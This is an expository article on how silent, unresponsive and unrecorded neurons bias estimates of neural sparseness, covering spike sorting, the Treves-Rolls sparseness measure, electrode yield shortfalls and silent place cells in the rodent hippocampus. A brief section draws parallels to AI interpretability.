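# Sampling bias from silent and unrecorded neurons, and its lessons for AI interpretability

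## Recording methods, silent neurons and measures of sparseness

Neuroscientists study how the brain represents the world largely by recording single neurons and checking what each one responds to. No recording captures every neuron. An electrode detects a neuron only when it fires, and experimenters have often searched for cells that respond to the stimulus they are using, so published samples under-count neurons that fire rarely or never. This sampling bias affects estimates of how many neurons help represent a given image or sound and how specialised each neuron is. Researchers in AI interpretability, who try to explain what happens inside artificial neural networks, face a similar problem. They can read every element of a network, but they often write about the elements whose meaning is clearest.

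### Recording methods

A neuron signals to other neurons with spikes (also called action potentials), voltage pulses that last about a millisecond. In extracellular recording, the experimenter lowers an electrode, either a fine metal wire or a silicon probe, into the brain and measures the voltage just outside the cells. Pedreira, Martinez and colleagues (2012), in *How many neurons can we see with current spike sorting algorithms?*, describe three zones around the electrode's tip. Within about 50 micrometres, spikes are large enough for an analyst to tell one neuron's from another's. Out to about 140 micrometres, spikes still rise above the noise but are too small to separate, so analysts group them together as "multiunit" activity. Spikes from farther away only add to the noise, and a neuron that does not fire cannot be detected at any distance.

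Several neurons usually fire within the inner zone, and spike sorting separates their spikes by waveform shape. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual steps: filter the voltage trace to keep a band such as 300 to 3000 Hz, estimate the noise and set a threshold above it, reduce each waveform that crosses the threshold to a few numerical features, and group similar waveforms into clusters. Each cluster that appears to come from one neuron is called a unit. Spikes can be assigned to the wrong unit because a neuron's spikes change shape during a rapid burst and because two neighbours can have spikes of nearly the same shape. A unit may therefore contain spikes from several cells, and those wrongly included from neighbouring neurons are called its contamination.

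Spike sorting also makes quiet cells harder to detect. According to the modelling paper *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns*, a sorting algorithm needs tens of spikes from a cell before it will create a cluster for it. A neuron that fires once every 100 seconds takes 50 minutes to produce 30 spikes. Pedreira and colleagues add that the small clusters of slow-firing neurons tend to be absorbed into larger clusters nearby.

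For decades, experimenters added to the bias through their choice of which cells to record. They normally advanced a single microelectrode slowly through the tissue until they found a vigorously firing cell. Silicon probes have many contacts and are inserted without this search, which removed much of the bias, but some remains. The review *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* compares recordings from Neuropixels, a dense silicon probe, with recordings from glass pipettes, which do not depend on firing. The slower-firing half of the neurons produced 8.7% of all spikes in the Neuropixels data and 4.1% in the pipette data, as one would expect if the probe were missing the slowest cells. The comparison is rough because the two datasets came from different cortical areas and from mice doing different things.

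In cell-attached recording, and the closely related juxtacellular recording, the experimenter brings a glass pipette into contact with one neuron and detects it by a rise in electrical resistance at the tip rather than by a spike. Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008) chose the cell-attached method for this reason in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*. They note that neurons may still differ in "patchability", meaning that some may be easier to attach a pipette to than others. This would bias the sample if patchability were correlated with firing rate or responsiveness. The larger drawback is low yield. The experimenter records neurons one after another, and the technique is difficult in freely moving animals, so a whole study may rest on about a hundred cells.

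Two-photon calcium imaging uses a laser microscope to film neurons carrying a fluorescent indicator, which brightens when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the cell fires. Inactive cells are visible too, so the experimenter can count them. The method misses cells without the indicator and most tissue deeper than a millimetre, but mainly it misses spikes in the cells it does film. In *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons*, Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021) modelled how spikes turn into fluorescence and found that the signal from isolated spikes is weakened while the signal from bursts is amplified. Four spikes in a quarter of a second can produce a signal many times larger than the signals from four spikes scattered over two seconds. A neuron that fires only isolated spikes could therefore appear silent.

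### Silent, unresponsive and unrecorded neurons

A silent neuron is a living neuron that fires no spikes, or almost none, during the recording. Pipette recordings provide the clearest examples. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* reports that O'Connor and colleagues classed 14 of 106 cells as silent in the mouse barrel cortex, the region that handles touch from the whiskers. Their cut-off was 0.01 spikes per second, or one every 100 seconds.

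An unresponsive neuron fires, but does not respond reliably to any stimulus in the experiment. Half of the neurons that Hromádka and colleagues tested in rat auditory cortex showed no change in firing rate for any sound presented, although the median spontaneous rate across their sample was 2.8 spikes per second. Some cells in that half may have fired too little for a change to register, which would make them closer to silent neurons. Some might also have responded strongly to a sound that the experiment did not include.

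An unrecorded neuron lies within the electrode's reach but does not appear as a separate unit. In one of their simulated recordings, Pedreira and colleagues placed six active neurons close to the electrode tip. The expert who sorted the recording identified three correctly but merged the other three into a single unit because their spike shapes overlapped. Sorting those three by themselves separated them correctly, so the other cells around them had contributed to the error.

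The overlap between silent and unrecorded neurons depends on the recording method. An extracellular electrode never detects a silent neuron, while a pipette or a microscope can register it as silent. Many unrecorded neurons do fire, however. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* contrasts the about one hundred neurons expected within reach of a single electrode with the fewer than ten usually reported, and *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* attributes gaps of this kind mostly to slow-firing cells.

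Some authors use "silent" more loosely than this. Rey and colleagues apply it to a hippocampal neuron that averaged 0.5 spikes per second. The neuron fired about 570 times in the 19-minute session, whereas the barrel cortex cut-off would have allowed it 11 spikes. Gauld, a neuroscientist who spoke to Medical Xpress (2024), uses the word for neurons that show no task-related activity, a description that also fits many unresponsive cells. Such cells still work. In *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition can be recruited*, neurons that did not respond to whisker stimuli responded reliably when the experimenters stimulated them directly with light.

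### Two kinds of sparseness and one formula

A neural code is sparse when few neurons carry it at a time, but the term has two technical senses. Population sparseness is how few neurons account for the response to a single stimulus. Lifetime sparseness is how few stimuli account for a single neuron's response, which makes it one measure of selectivity, or how sharply a neuron distinguishes some inputs from others.

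Population sparseness and the selectivity of individual neurons can be at opposite extremes. Take ten neurons and ten stimuli. If one neuron responds equally to every stimulus and the other nine never fire, population sparseness is as high as it can be for each stimulus, yet the active neuron has no selectivity. If all ten neurons respond equally to the same stimulus and to nothing else, each is perfectly selective, but the population response to that stimulus is as dense as possible. Berkes, White and Fiser note in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* that the averages of the two measures agree when neurons are statistically independent of one another, which real neurons are not.

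Both senses share a formula, which Treves and Rolls introduced:

a = (mean rate)² / (mean of squared rates)

The means are taken over neurons for a fixed stimulus to measure population sparseness, and over stimuli for a fixed neuron to measure lifetime sparseness. Suppose k of n neurons fire at the same rate r and the rest are silent. The mean rate is kr/n and the mean squared rate is kr²/n, so *a* is k/n, the share of neurons that are active. When rates are unequal, *a* is a graded version of that share and requires no threshold for what counts as active. It ranges from 1/n when one unit is active to 1 when all units are equally active, as noted in *Creative destruction*, a simulation study of brain networks.

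A high a therefore means a dense code. The rescaled form in common use turns the scale round, and Berkes and colleagues credit it to Vinje and Gallant's *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*:

S = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/n)

S is 0 when all responses are equal and 1 when only one response is nonzero. But in *Population imaging at subcellular resolution supports specific and local inhibition*, a study of the olfactory bulb, a lifetime sparseness near 1 means that all odours drive the cell about equally, so readers need to know the convention to interpret a value. Other papers use the response fraction, which is the share of presented stimuli that drive a neuron above a set threshold. Some of them call it "sparsity", although a low response fraction indicates high selectivity.

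### What happens when silent cells go missing

Suppose a stimulus drives 10 of 100 neurons at 10 Hz (10 spikes per second) and another 10 at 5 Hz, while the remaining 80 stay silent throughout the recording. An extracellular electrode array with perfect spike sorting would identify the 20 active cells. With imperfect sorting, it might identify fewer, for example by merging each 10 Hz cell with a 5 Hz neighbour.

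| Sample | n | Mean rate (Hz) | Mean squared rate | a | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 100 | 1.5 | 12.5 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Active neurons only | 20 | 7.5 | 62.5 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Active neurons merged in pairs | 10 | 15 | 225 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The same response to the same stimulus looks sparse in the top row and almost uniform in the middle row. In the bottom row it does not look sparse at all, because all ten units fire at 15 Hz.

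The size of the error follows from the formula, which can be written with sums instead of means as a = (Σr)² / (n Σr²). Silent cells add zero to both sums, so (Σr)² / Σr² is the same with or without them. Here it is 150² / 1250 = 18, which can be read as the effective number of active neurons. Dividing 18 by all 100 cells gives an a of 0.18, while dividing it by the 20 recorded cells gives 0.90. If N is the number of all cells and n the number recorded, dropping silent cells multiplies a by exactly N/n, which is five in this case. Dropping them also lowers S, though not by a simple factor, unless only one neuron is firing.

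An analyst who knew N could correct the measured a by multiplying it by n/N. The correction is exact only if the missing cells are silent for the whole recording. If the 80 quiet neurons each fire at 0.5 Hz, the true a is 0.28, and losing them inflates a by a factor of a little over three. A neuron that is silent for this stimulus but fires to others still has its own unit, so it correctly enters the calculation as a zero.

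Lifetime sparseness is undefined for a neuron that never fires, because a is then zero divided by zero. An average over the population therefore leaves out silent cells, even if the microscope detects all of them. (Berkes and colleagues had the same problem with population sparseness and discarded time bins in which no neuron fired.) A neuron that fires only one spike in the entire experiment has S = 1 whatever its real preferences are, because it has responded to only one stimulus. For this reason alone, a method that detects more slow-firing cells will give higher average selectivity, at least until the experimenter collects more spikes.

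### Which way the bias runs

Failing to record silent cells makes a code look denser than it is. Merging and contamination usually make single cells look less selective too. For example, two neurons that each respond to a different one of ten stimuli both have S = 1, but a unit that combines them responds to two stimuli and, if the responses are equal, has S = 0.89. There is evidence that such errors have affected published findings. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*, a study of the primary visual cortex of awake monkeys, found considerably sparser responses than expected from earlier single-unit recordings. Electrode errors may not explain the whole gap, since imaging misses isolated spikes, which makes responses look sparser than they are.

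Reporting only sharply tuned cells has the opposite effect. If 10 neurons in 100 respond to a single stimulus each and the other 90 respond equally to everything, average lifetime sparseness is 0.10, but the average for the ten alone is 1. Researchers sometimes select cells this way openly and for good reasons. Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the neuronal representation of stimuli*, wanted to know how neurons in the temporal cortex of macaques represent faces, so they analysed how cells that met a criterion of face selectivity responded to 23 faces and 45 other images. Their figures describe face-selective neurons, and bias arises if readers apply them to the temporal cortex in general.

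Searching for responsive cells is harder to classify. *More than expected*, on the monkey's lateral geniculate nucleus (a relay between eye and cortex), cites the concern that a hand-driven electrode and a search stimulus together favour the neurons an experimenter prefers. The search misses silent and unresponsive neurons, so the measured share of neurons that respond is too high. Its effect on measured selectivity depends on how the experimenter searches. If the experimenter always uses the same search stimulus, a neuron that responds to nine stimuli in ten is much more likely to be found than one that responds to one in ten, so the sample is biased towards broad tuning. If the experimenter adjusts the stimulus until each cell fires strongly, then keeps the cells with the cleanest tuning, the sample is biased towards narrow tuning.

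The bias is sometimes small. *A method to estimate the number of neurons supporting visual orientation discrimination* uses single-electrode recordings in which about 75% of neurons in the middle and upper layers of the primary visual cortex were sharply tuned for orientation. The paper notes that the electrodes may have favoured responsive, fast-firing cells and so overstated the share. Recordings from implanted arrays, which are made without searching for responsive cells, gave a consistent figure for the upper layers. Arrays also miss neurons that stay silent throughout the recording, so the agreement covers only neurons that fire.

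### Terms from AI interpretability

An artificial neuron is one element of a hidden layer in a neural network, and it has one activation value for each input. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of input, so no single description fits it. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active elements of a large learned set. Each learned element is called a latent, and a latent that someone has given a meaning is called a feature.

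The sparseness formulas also work with activations in place of firing rates, as long as the activations are not negative. *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models* computes the sparseness measure *a* for each hidden neuron across a set of inputs, then averages it over the network. Software can record the activation of every artificial neuron on every input. Researchers still have to choose the inputs and which neurons to describe, and *a* is undefined for a neuron that never activates on the chosen inputs, just as it is for a silent cell.

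## How many neurons an electrode should detect and how many it does

An electrode in the rat hippocampus should have well over a hundred neurons close enough for an analyst to tell their spikes apart, yet a recording from a single contact usually yields about six units at most. Neuroscientists have proposed that the missing cells are silent, that the electrode has killed them, that the body of the probe blocks their signals, or that spike sorting has merged them with their neighbours. Silent cells and merged units distort estimates of sparseness in the ways already described, whereas neurons that the electrode kills shrink the sample but skew it only if they would have responded differently from the survivors.

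### The expected count

The estimate starts from how far away an electrode can detect a neuron's spikes. In *Intracellular features predicted by extracellular recordings in the hippocampus in vivo*, Henze, Borhegyi and colleagues (2000) recorded neurons in the rat hippocampus from inside and outside the cell at the same time. The electrode inside a cell showed when it fired, so the researchers could find even its small spikes on nearby extracellular electrodes. Researchers usually cite this experiment and a 2004 review by György Buzsáki, one of the paper's authors, for the two radii around an electrode's tip, 50 micrometres for spikes that can be separated by neuron and 140 micrometres for spikes that can be detected.

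A sphere with a radius of 50 micrometres has a volume of (4/3)π × 0.05³, or about 0.00052 cubic millimetres. Pedreira and colleagues assume a density of 300,000 neurons per cubic millimetre for the rat hippocampus, which puts about 157 neurons in the sphere. The Allen Institute estimates 90,000 per cubic millimetre for mouse visual cortex, which would put about 47 in the sphere.

A direct count in another part of the brain, the motor cortex of rats, gives a lower number. In *Post-explant profiling of subcellular-scale carbon fiber intracortical electrodes and surrounding neurons* (2023), Letner, Patel and colleagues implanted carbon fibres 6.8 micrometres wide. Weeks later they removed the fibres, imaged the tissue and traced every neuron within 50 micrometres of where the tips had been. They found about 35,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, or 82% of the density at the matching place in the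 other hemisphere. Healthy tissue would therefore have about 22 neurons within 50 micrometres of a tip.

They also estimated a shorter radius for separable spikes, about 31 micrometres, which is roughly the distance to the fourth-closest neuron. They assumed that the largest unit came from the nearest neuron, the second largest from the second nearest, and so on. If a neuron near the tip were silent, the recorded spikes would come from cells farther away than assumed, and the true radius would be longer. The estimate therefore depends on the nearest neurons all firing, so it cannot be evidence that they do.

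| Tissue | Neurons per mm³ | Within 31 µm | Within 50 µm | Within 140 µm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat hippocampus | 300,000 | 37 | 157 | 3,450 |
| Mouse visual cortex | 90,000 | 11 | 47 | 1,030 |
| Rat motor cortex, layer V | 42,700 | 5 | 22 | 490 |

A uniform sphere is an approximation in any of these tissues. Most cell bodies in the hippocampus lie in a thin layer, so part of the sphere can extend into tissue that contains few of them, and applying the layer's density to the whole sphere then overstates the total. Neurons at the same distance also produce spikes of different sizes, depending on their size and orientation. A big cell at 60 micrometres may be easier to separate than a small one at 40, so detection declines gradually with distance instead of stopping at a fixed radius. Small errors in the radius also change the count substantially, because volume grows with the cube of the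 radius. Using 40 micrometres instead of 50 reduces the count by about half.

### The number detected

Pedreira and colleagues put the typical maximum at six neurons per electrode, and recent human recordings average fewer. In *Human neuron activity during an 83-minute movie from 2,286 neurons*, Darcher, Gerken and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons in 29 epilepsy patients while they watched a film. The patients already had electrodes in the temporal lobe for clinical reasons, and each electrode carried a bundle of eight fine recording wires.

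The researchers reported an average yield of 2.02 neurons per wire, but they averaged only over wires with at least one unit, and their 2,286 "neurons" comprise 1,190 single units and 1,096 multiunits. The 245 bundles that yielded at least one unit had 1,960 wires in total. Over all of those wires, the yield is about 1.2 units per wire, or 0.6 if only single units count.

Human brain tissue is less densely packed with neurons than the rat hippocampus, so 157 is the wrong number to compare these yields with. The same caution applies to yields from the cortex of rats and mice. Detecting six units is a shortfall of 96% if the expected number is 157, but only 73% if it is 22, and an argument that explains the larger shortfall may not be needed to explain all of the smaller one.

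### The case for silent neurons

According to *The dark matter of the brain* (Ovsepian, 2019), Robinson compared the number of units recorded in monkeys with the calculated number of nearby cells as early as 1968, and concluded that most neurons were inactive or fired extremely rarely. In 2006 the idea was named "dark matter", after the material that astronomers cannot see but infer from its effects.

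Anatomy puts a hundred or more neurons within range of an electrode, but sorting finds only a few of them. Methods that do not depend on spikes, such as recording through a glass pipette, show that rarely firing neurons exist in many brain areas, and the argument is that these neurons probably make up the difference. If so, the silent share could be very high, and *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* recounts the suggestion that it exceeds 90% of cortical neurons. The original argument was about a broader group, "dark neurons", which included cells that fire only to very specific stimuli.

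Energy use offers some independent support. The review *Commonly Overlooked Factors in Biocompatibility Studies of Neural Implants* presents a "quiet brain" hypothesis, which holds that the human brain uses 20% of the body's oxygen but has only enough energy for occasional spikes from a small subset of its neurons. But an energy limit constrains the total number of spikes more directly than their distribution across neurons. A hundred neurons firing once every ten seconds produce as many spikes as ten neurons firing once a second while the other ninety stay silent. The energy argument makes a low average rate likely, and a spike sorter would miss many cells at such a rate, but it doesn't show that most neurons never fire.

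The larger problem is that the 90% figure for silent neurons comes from subtraction, so it also includes neurons that were missed because they were dead, shielded or merged.

### Tissue damage and insulation

Early designers of neural implants blamed the electrode. *Commonly Overlooked Factors in Biocompatibility Studies of Neural Implants* lists the problems they suspected: insertion ruptures cells and coats the electrode with torn membrane, the tip lodges inside a glial cell (a non-neuronal brain cell), the metal surface is damaged, or compressed tissue blocks the signal.

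Probes do damage the tissue around them. Letner and colleagues cite measurements in which only 40% of the normal density of neurons remained within 50 micrometres of conventional silicon probes, and 60% within 100 micrometres. Those probes had been in the brain for long periods, so the figures may overstate the loss on the day of insertion. Even if only 40% of the 157 hippocampal neurons remained, that would leave 63, about ten times as many as a single electrode yields.

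The surviving cells may not be normal either. Neurons close to the carbon fibres were stretched, and their cell bodies were 23% smaller on average than those in the other hemisphere, even though the fibres did much less harm than silicon. Letner and colleagues also cite work that found a shift towards inhibitory activity around silicon implants. If damage makes living neurons fire less, the electrode could be silencing some cells, and damage and silence would overlap as explanations for the undetected neurons.

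Insulation matters mainly for flat silicon probes, whose contacts sit on one face of an insulating shank. In the worst case, the shank would hide every neuron behind it, or half the sphere. With 40% survival as well, a fifth of the original count would remain, or 31 neurons in the rat hippocampus, nine in mouse visual cortex and four in the deep layer of rat motor cortex.

Pedreira and colleagues judged that damage, insulation and sparse firing together could hardly account for the gap. That judgement fits the hippocampal neuron density they used. In sparser tissue, damage and insulation alone could bring the expected number of neurons close to the number experimenters find, at least under pessimistic assumptions about a long-implanted probe. But these two factors cannot explain the gap for every kind of electrode, because a thin wire has no flat shank to shield it and carbon fibres kill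 few cells.

### Sorting errors

Sorting would be difficult even if every neuron near the electrode fired, because many spikes would have similar amplitudes. Pedreira and colleagues assumed that spike amplitude falls with the square of distance and is 60 microvolts at 50 micrometres. In the hippocampus, that puts more than 30 of the 157 neurons between 60 and 70 microvolts, about ten between 100 and 110, and about two-thirds between 60 and 120. Letner and colleagues used a point-source model, in which amplitude is inversely proportional to distance. That model would put about 58 neurons between 60 and 70 microvolts. Analysts can also use spike shape, but shapes overlap too.

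We can measure how many neurons sorting recovers only if we know how many are present, and nobody knows that in real tissue. Pedreira and colleagues therefore built 95 artificial ten-minute recordings, five for each number of nearby neurons from 2 to 20. They used a library of 594 average spike shapes from monkey brains. Thousands of superimposed small spikes supplied the background noise, and 20 neurons farther from the electrode supplied multiunit activity. Each nearby neuron fired at random times, at an average rate between 0.1 and 2 spikes per second.

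Three experts sorted all 95 recordings without knowing the answers. They used the program Wave_clus and corrected its output by hand where it looked wrong. A cluster counted as a hit if at least half of its spikes came from one neuron and it captured at least half of that neuron's spikes. Any other cluster that an expert reported as a neuron was a false positive.

| Neurons present | Average hits | Average misses | Average false positives |
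|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 10.3 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 2.5 |

The experts found nearly every neuron when there were few, but hits levelled off at about eight to ten however many more the recording contained. The high value at 16 is probably chance, since each row is based on five recordings and the average at 17 was only 6.5. The three experts reached similar totals, and a second sorting program, KlustaKwik, gave very similar results, so the ceiling is not due to one person's habits or one algorithm. False positives stayed below three on average. The experts therefore rarely split one neuron into several clusters, and they had merged most of the missing neurons into clusters with others.

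In the crowded recordings, the experts missed around 80% of neurons that fired fewer than 0.5 spikes per second and around 50% of the rest. Pedreira and colleagues attribute this partly to the step that reduces each waveform to a few features. The program chooses features that distinguish most of the spikes, which come mainly from the busiest neurons, so it may discard the features that would identify a quiet one. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* describes a related weakness in template sorting, in which the analyst first chooses an example spike shape for each neuron. This method can miss a sparsely firing neuron if the stimulus that excites it does not appear while the analyst is choosing the templates.

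These miss rates can change the make-up of a sample considerably. If firing rates are spread evenly between 0.1 and 2 spikes per second, about four neurons in a recording of 20 are slow, firing below 0.5. Experts who find 20% of those four and 50% of the other 16 get about nine units, close to the observed ceiling, and slow neurons make up only a tenth of them instead of a fifth. Real populations probably contain many more slow neurons than that. If 16 of the 20 were slow and the miss rates stayed the same, the experts would find about five units, which is a normal yield for a real electrode. A low yield can therefore occur even when every neuron is active. This is only an illustration, because the miss rates might well improve with fewer fast-firing neurons to hide the slow ones.

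In some respects the simulations were easier than real data. Spikes never overlapped in time, as real ones do, and a cluster could be nearly half contamination and still count as a hit. Every simulated neuron fired at least 0.1 spikes per second, while experimenters have reported cortical cells that fire at rates below 0.05.

Whether sorting errors can explain the whole shortfall depends on what simulations with more than 20 neurons would show. Within the range tested, a yield of four units usually means four or five active neurons, and a yield of six means between six and ten. If real recordings follow the same pattern, electrodes have few active neurons around them, and most of the expected cells must be quiet, dead or out of range. But with 50 or 100 active neurons, the clusters might blur together so badly that hits would fall again, and a yield of six could then come from one of these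 crowded recordings. Pedreira and colleagues did not test that case. They claim only that sorting is one of the main reasons for the low yield, and their evidence supports that.

### Whether denser probes have closed the gap

A probe with several contacts records each spike from several positions, which helps an analyst separate two neurons whose spikes look alike from one position. Pedreira and colleagues say a tetrode, a bundle of four closely spaced wires, yields up to about 20 neurons in a region that contains more than 100. They also describe a cortical recording with a 54-contact probe. An analyst found eight units using only four adjacent contacts and ten using all of them, because one of the eight turned out to be three neurons.

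Extra contacts thus recover neurons that sorting had merged, but not neurons that are silent or fire too rarely to form a cluster. Neuropixels probes record hundreds of neurons at once, but these are spread along a shank several millimetres long, so the total does not show what share of nearby neurons the probes record. According to *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques*, the number of neurons recorded at once has doubled every seven years since the 1950s, mostly through better electrodes, with no matching improvement in sorting.

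To measure the share directly, researchers would need to know where every neuron near a probe is and when it fires. Letner and colleagues review earlier attempts to collect this "ground truth" and find that each was limited. Some used older electrode designs, some used tissue slices or simulated data, and recordings beside modern probes located the neurons only coarsely. Their own carbon fibres show the neurons' positions precisely but not which of them fired. So in 2023 nobody could yet say how many of the neurons within 50 micrometres a modern probe detects, although modern probes had certainly reduced the part of the shortfall caused by merging.

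### Whether the silent neurons are permanently silent

Ovsepian extends the dark matter argument, holding that most neurons in the intact brain are permanently silent. He sees them as obsolete circuits, left over from evolution, that inhibition keeps switched off. Because a switched-off circuit has no effect on behaviour, natural selection cannot remove it. He thinks these cells sometimes become active again during stress or disease.

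His evidence does not support a claim this strong. The headline figure, that 60 to 90% of neurons are silent, includes cells that "show very sparse firing" as well as cells that never fire. Several of the studies behind it also concern whether cells respond to stimuli, rather than whether they fire at all. Ovsepian cites Hromádka and colleagues for the claim that most auditory neurons do not respond to sound, but most neurons in that study fired spontaneously. He also cites a multi-contact recording in cats for the claim that over 90% of sampled cells were permanently inactive. An extracellular probe cannot sample an inactive cell, so this figure has to come from comparing the number of recorded units with an expected count, which restates the original shortfall.

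His comparison with the retina is more persuasive. He reports that recordings there find about 80% of neurons firing, so extracellular electrodes do not always miss most of the cells around them. But these retinal cells form a thin sheet that an experimenter can lay flat against an array of contacts, which makes them much easier to record than cells deep in the cortex.

In *Silent Neurons*, Neuroskeptic, a pseudonymous blogger for *Discover* magazine, objects that no experiment of this kind could show that a neuron is permanently silent. He imagines 12 neurons and a few stimuli, each of which activates two or three cells. Five of the 12 respond to nothing in the experiment, but a wider range of stimuli might activate every one of them. To show that a neuron never responds, an experimenter would have to try every possible stimulus, which nobody has done. Ovsepian acknowledges that narrow tuning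 might explain the inactive cells but replies that nobody has shown it can do so across the whole brain. Neuroskeptic answers that the burden of proof falls on whoever claims absolute silence. That seems right, since the narrow-tuning explanation requires only kinds of cells that researchers have already found.

Recording time limits what can be inferred from a neuron's silence as much as the choice of stimuli does. If a neuron fires at random with an average rate r, the chance that it stays silent for T seconds is e^(−rT), which drops to 5% when rT is about 3. Ten minutes without a spike therefore rules out only rates above 0.005 spikes per second, at the usual 95% level. A cell just under that limit would still fire about 18 times an hour on average. If it fired all those spikes in a single burst, and only in particular circumstances, ten silent minutes would reveal even less.

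Experiments that force neurons to fire show that many quiet cells still work. In the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampal region, *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration* reports that 163 of 190 recordings from exploring rats came from silent neurons, yet a small injected current readily made such cells spike. *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition* attributes the quietness of unresponsive cells in the mouse cortex to strong inhibition while the animal processes touch from its whiskers. This fits the mechanism Ovsepian proposed, but not the idea that the silencing is permanent, because the brain has circuits that could lift the inhibition. Neither experiment shows how often that happens in an animal's ordinary life, and nobody has recorded most silent neurons for long enough to find out.

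## Silent cells in the rodent hippocampus

A neuron may be silent because it is permanently quiet or because the stimulus it responds to has not yet occurred. These possibilities are easier to tell apart in the hippocampus of rats and mice than in most brain areas, because many hippocampal neurons respond to the animal's location, which an experimenter can easily change.

Neuroscientists call these neurons place cells. In *The firing of hippocampal place cells predicts the future position*, Muller and Kubie (1989) describe each one as firing almost exclusively while the rat is in a restricted part of its environment, the cell's place field. A cell with a field in one environment may have a different field in another, or not fire there at all. *The 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* calls this change remapping. Much of the evidence on silent cells comes from the pyramidal cells of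 CA1, a region of the hippocampus.

Best and Thompson (1989) recall in *Persistence, reticence, and opportunism of place-field activity in hippocampal neurons* that early studies found a place field in almost every cell they encountered. But the electrodes used in those early studies could not show how many neighbouring cells were silent.

### Cells found under anaesthesia

The first hint of silent cells came in 1974, when Olmstead and Best lowered electrodes into anaesthetised rats until each electrode picked up a clear cell, then cemented the electrodes in place. When the rats woke, only 10 to 20% of the electrodes still recorded a well-isolated cell, and the researchers assumed they had lost the others. But when they anaesthetised the rats again at the end of the experiment, clear activity returned on most of the silent electrodes they checked.

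Best and Thompson turned this accident into a method. They gave rats with movable electrodes a mild dose of pentobarbital, a barbiturate anaesthetic, and advanced the electrodes until a well-isolated cell appeared. After recovering, each rat explored up to three environments: a maze with arms radiating from a centre, a walled drum and a rectangular chamber. Testing typically lasted more than 45 minutes. If the cell fired in none of the environments, they gave the rat a second dose to check that the electrode was still beside the cell, and discarded the data if nothing fired.

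Of the 273 cells they found this way, 218 (80%) were silent on the maze. Only 15% of the cells tested in the drum or the chamber were active there. In all, 63% of cells were silent in all three environments. Nearly every cell that fired in an environment had a place field there.

That last figure helps to separate the two explanations of silence. If the same fifth of the cells had been active in every environment, 80% would have been silent in all three. If each environment had activated its own random selection of cells, the expected share would be 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 58%. The observed 63% is much closer to 58%, so a cell's silence on the maze was a poor predictor of whether it would fire in the drum. The difference of five percentage points could come from a group of unusually quiet cells, from chance, or from the fact that not every rat visited every environment. Best and Thompson expected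 that testing more environments would activate more of the silent cells.

Their method also has a selection effect, because it finds only cells that fire under pentobarbital. If those cells tend to be quieter than average when the rat is awake, 80% is too high. The researchers got similar results with several drugs that act like benzodiazepines, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to pentobarbital, although those drugs act on the same receptor as pentobarbital.

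### Silent cells in the dentate gyrus

Recording through a pipette does not require a drug. In the dentate gyrus recordings already described, 163 of 190 neurons were silent and 27 (14%) were active. According to *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration*, the researchers confirmed that each silent recording came from a neuron, either by filling the cell with a label or by seeing it spike as the pipette lost contact. They injected current into only some cells.

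"Silent" refers to a much shorter period here than in the anaesthesia experiments. A recording had to last a little over 60 seconds, and a neuron counted as silent if it fired less than one spike per minute. A neuron that fires at random once every 30 seconds on average has a 14% chance of producing no spikes in a minute, so some of the 163 may have been slow rather than silent. A rat may also not cross a cell's place field in that time.

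The way the researchers selected cells also biased the count in two ways. Because they wanted active cells, they often abandoned a silent one before the minute was up, which made the silent share too low. They also left out unidentified active cells unless the spikes had a "shoulder", a bump in the waveform typical of granule cells, the main neurons of the dentate gyrus. This made the silent share too high, but probably not by much. Of 21 granule cells identified by labelling, 18 had the shoulder. At that rate, the rule would have excluded about one in seven active granule cells, and restoring them would raise the active share from 14% to about 16%. The number of abandoned silent cells is unknown, so the true share of active cells could be well below 14%.

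Unfamiliar surroundings did not explain the silence. During the first three days in an arena, 9 of 51 neurons were active, compared with 18 of 139 later, a difference well within chance. These recordings do not show whether the silent neurons would have fired in a different arena.

### Making silent cells fire in one place

In 2012 Albert Lee's laboratory at the Janelia research campus showed that a silent CA1 cell can acquire a place field almost at once. The researchers made whole-cell recordings in freely moving rats, using a pipette with access to the inside of a neuron to inject current and measure voltage changes too small to cause a spike. Janelia's *Voltage dependence of dendritic integration* describes how they passed a continuous current into cells that were silent in the environment. The cells began to fire at particular locations, even though the current was the same wherever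 the rat went.

According to *The interplay between somatic and dendritic inhibition* (Pedrosa and Clopath, 2020), silent cells show no bump in voltage at the cell body at any particular location. This counts against an ordinary threshold explanation, in which the cell already received slightly more input at one location and the current raised the resulting bump above the level needed to fire. The place field appeared abruptly once the current was on, its size depended little on the strength of the current, and the cell became silent and untuned again when the current stopped.

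The usual explanation is that input tuned to location reaches the cell's dendrites, the branches that receive signals, but spreads to the cell body only when the cell body's voltage is high enough. Pedrosa and Clopath simulated a neuron with such a gate between its dendrites and its body. A weak current produced no place field, while any current above a certain level produced a field of the same size. Without the gate, the field grew steadily with the current, unlike the fields in the rats. The simulation makes the gate plausible, but it cannot show that every silent cell receives tuned input, because the model assumes it.

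McKenzie and Huszar report a related result. When they used light to depolarise CA1 cells (raise the voltage inside them), place fields emerged at locations where the cells already had a weak drive. They suggest that the light unmasked fields that had been too weak to cause spikes.

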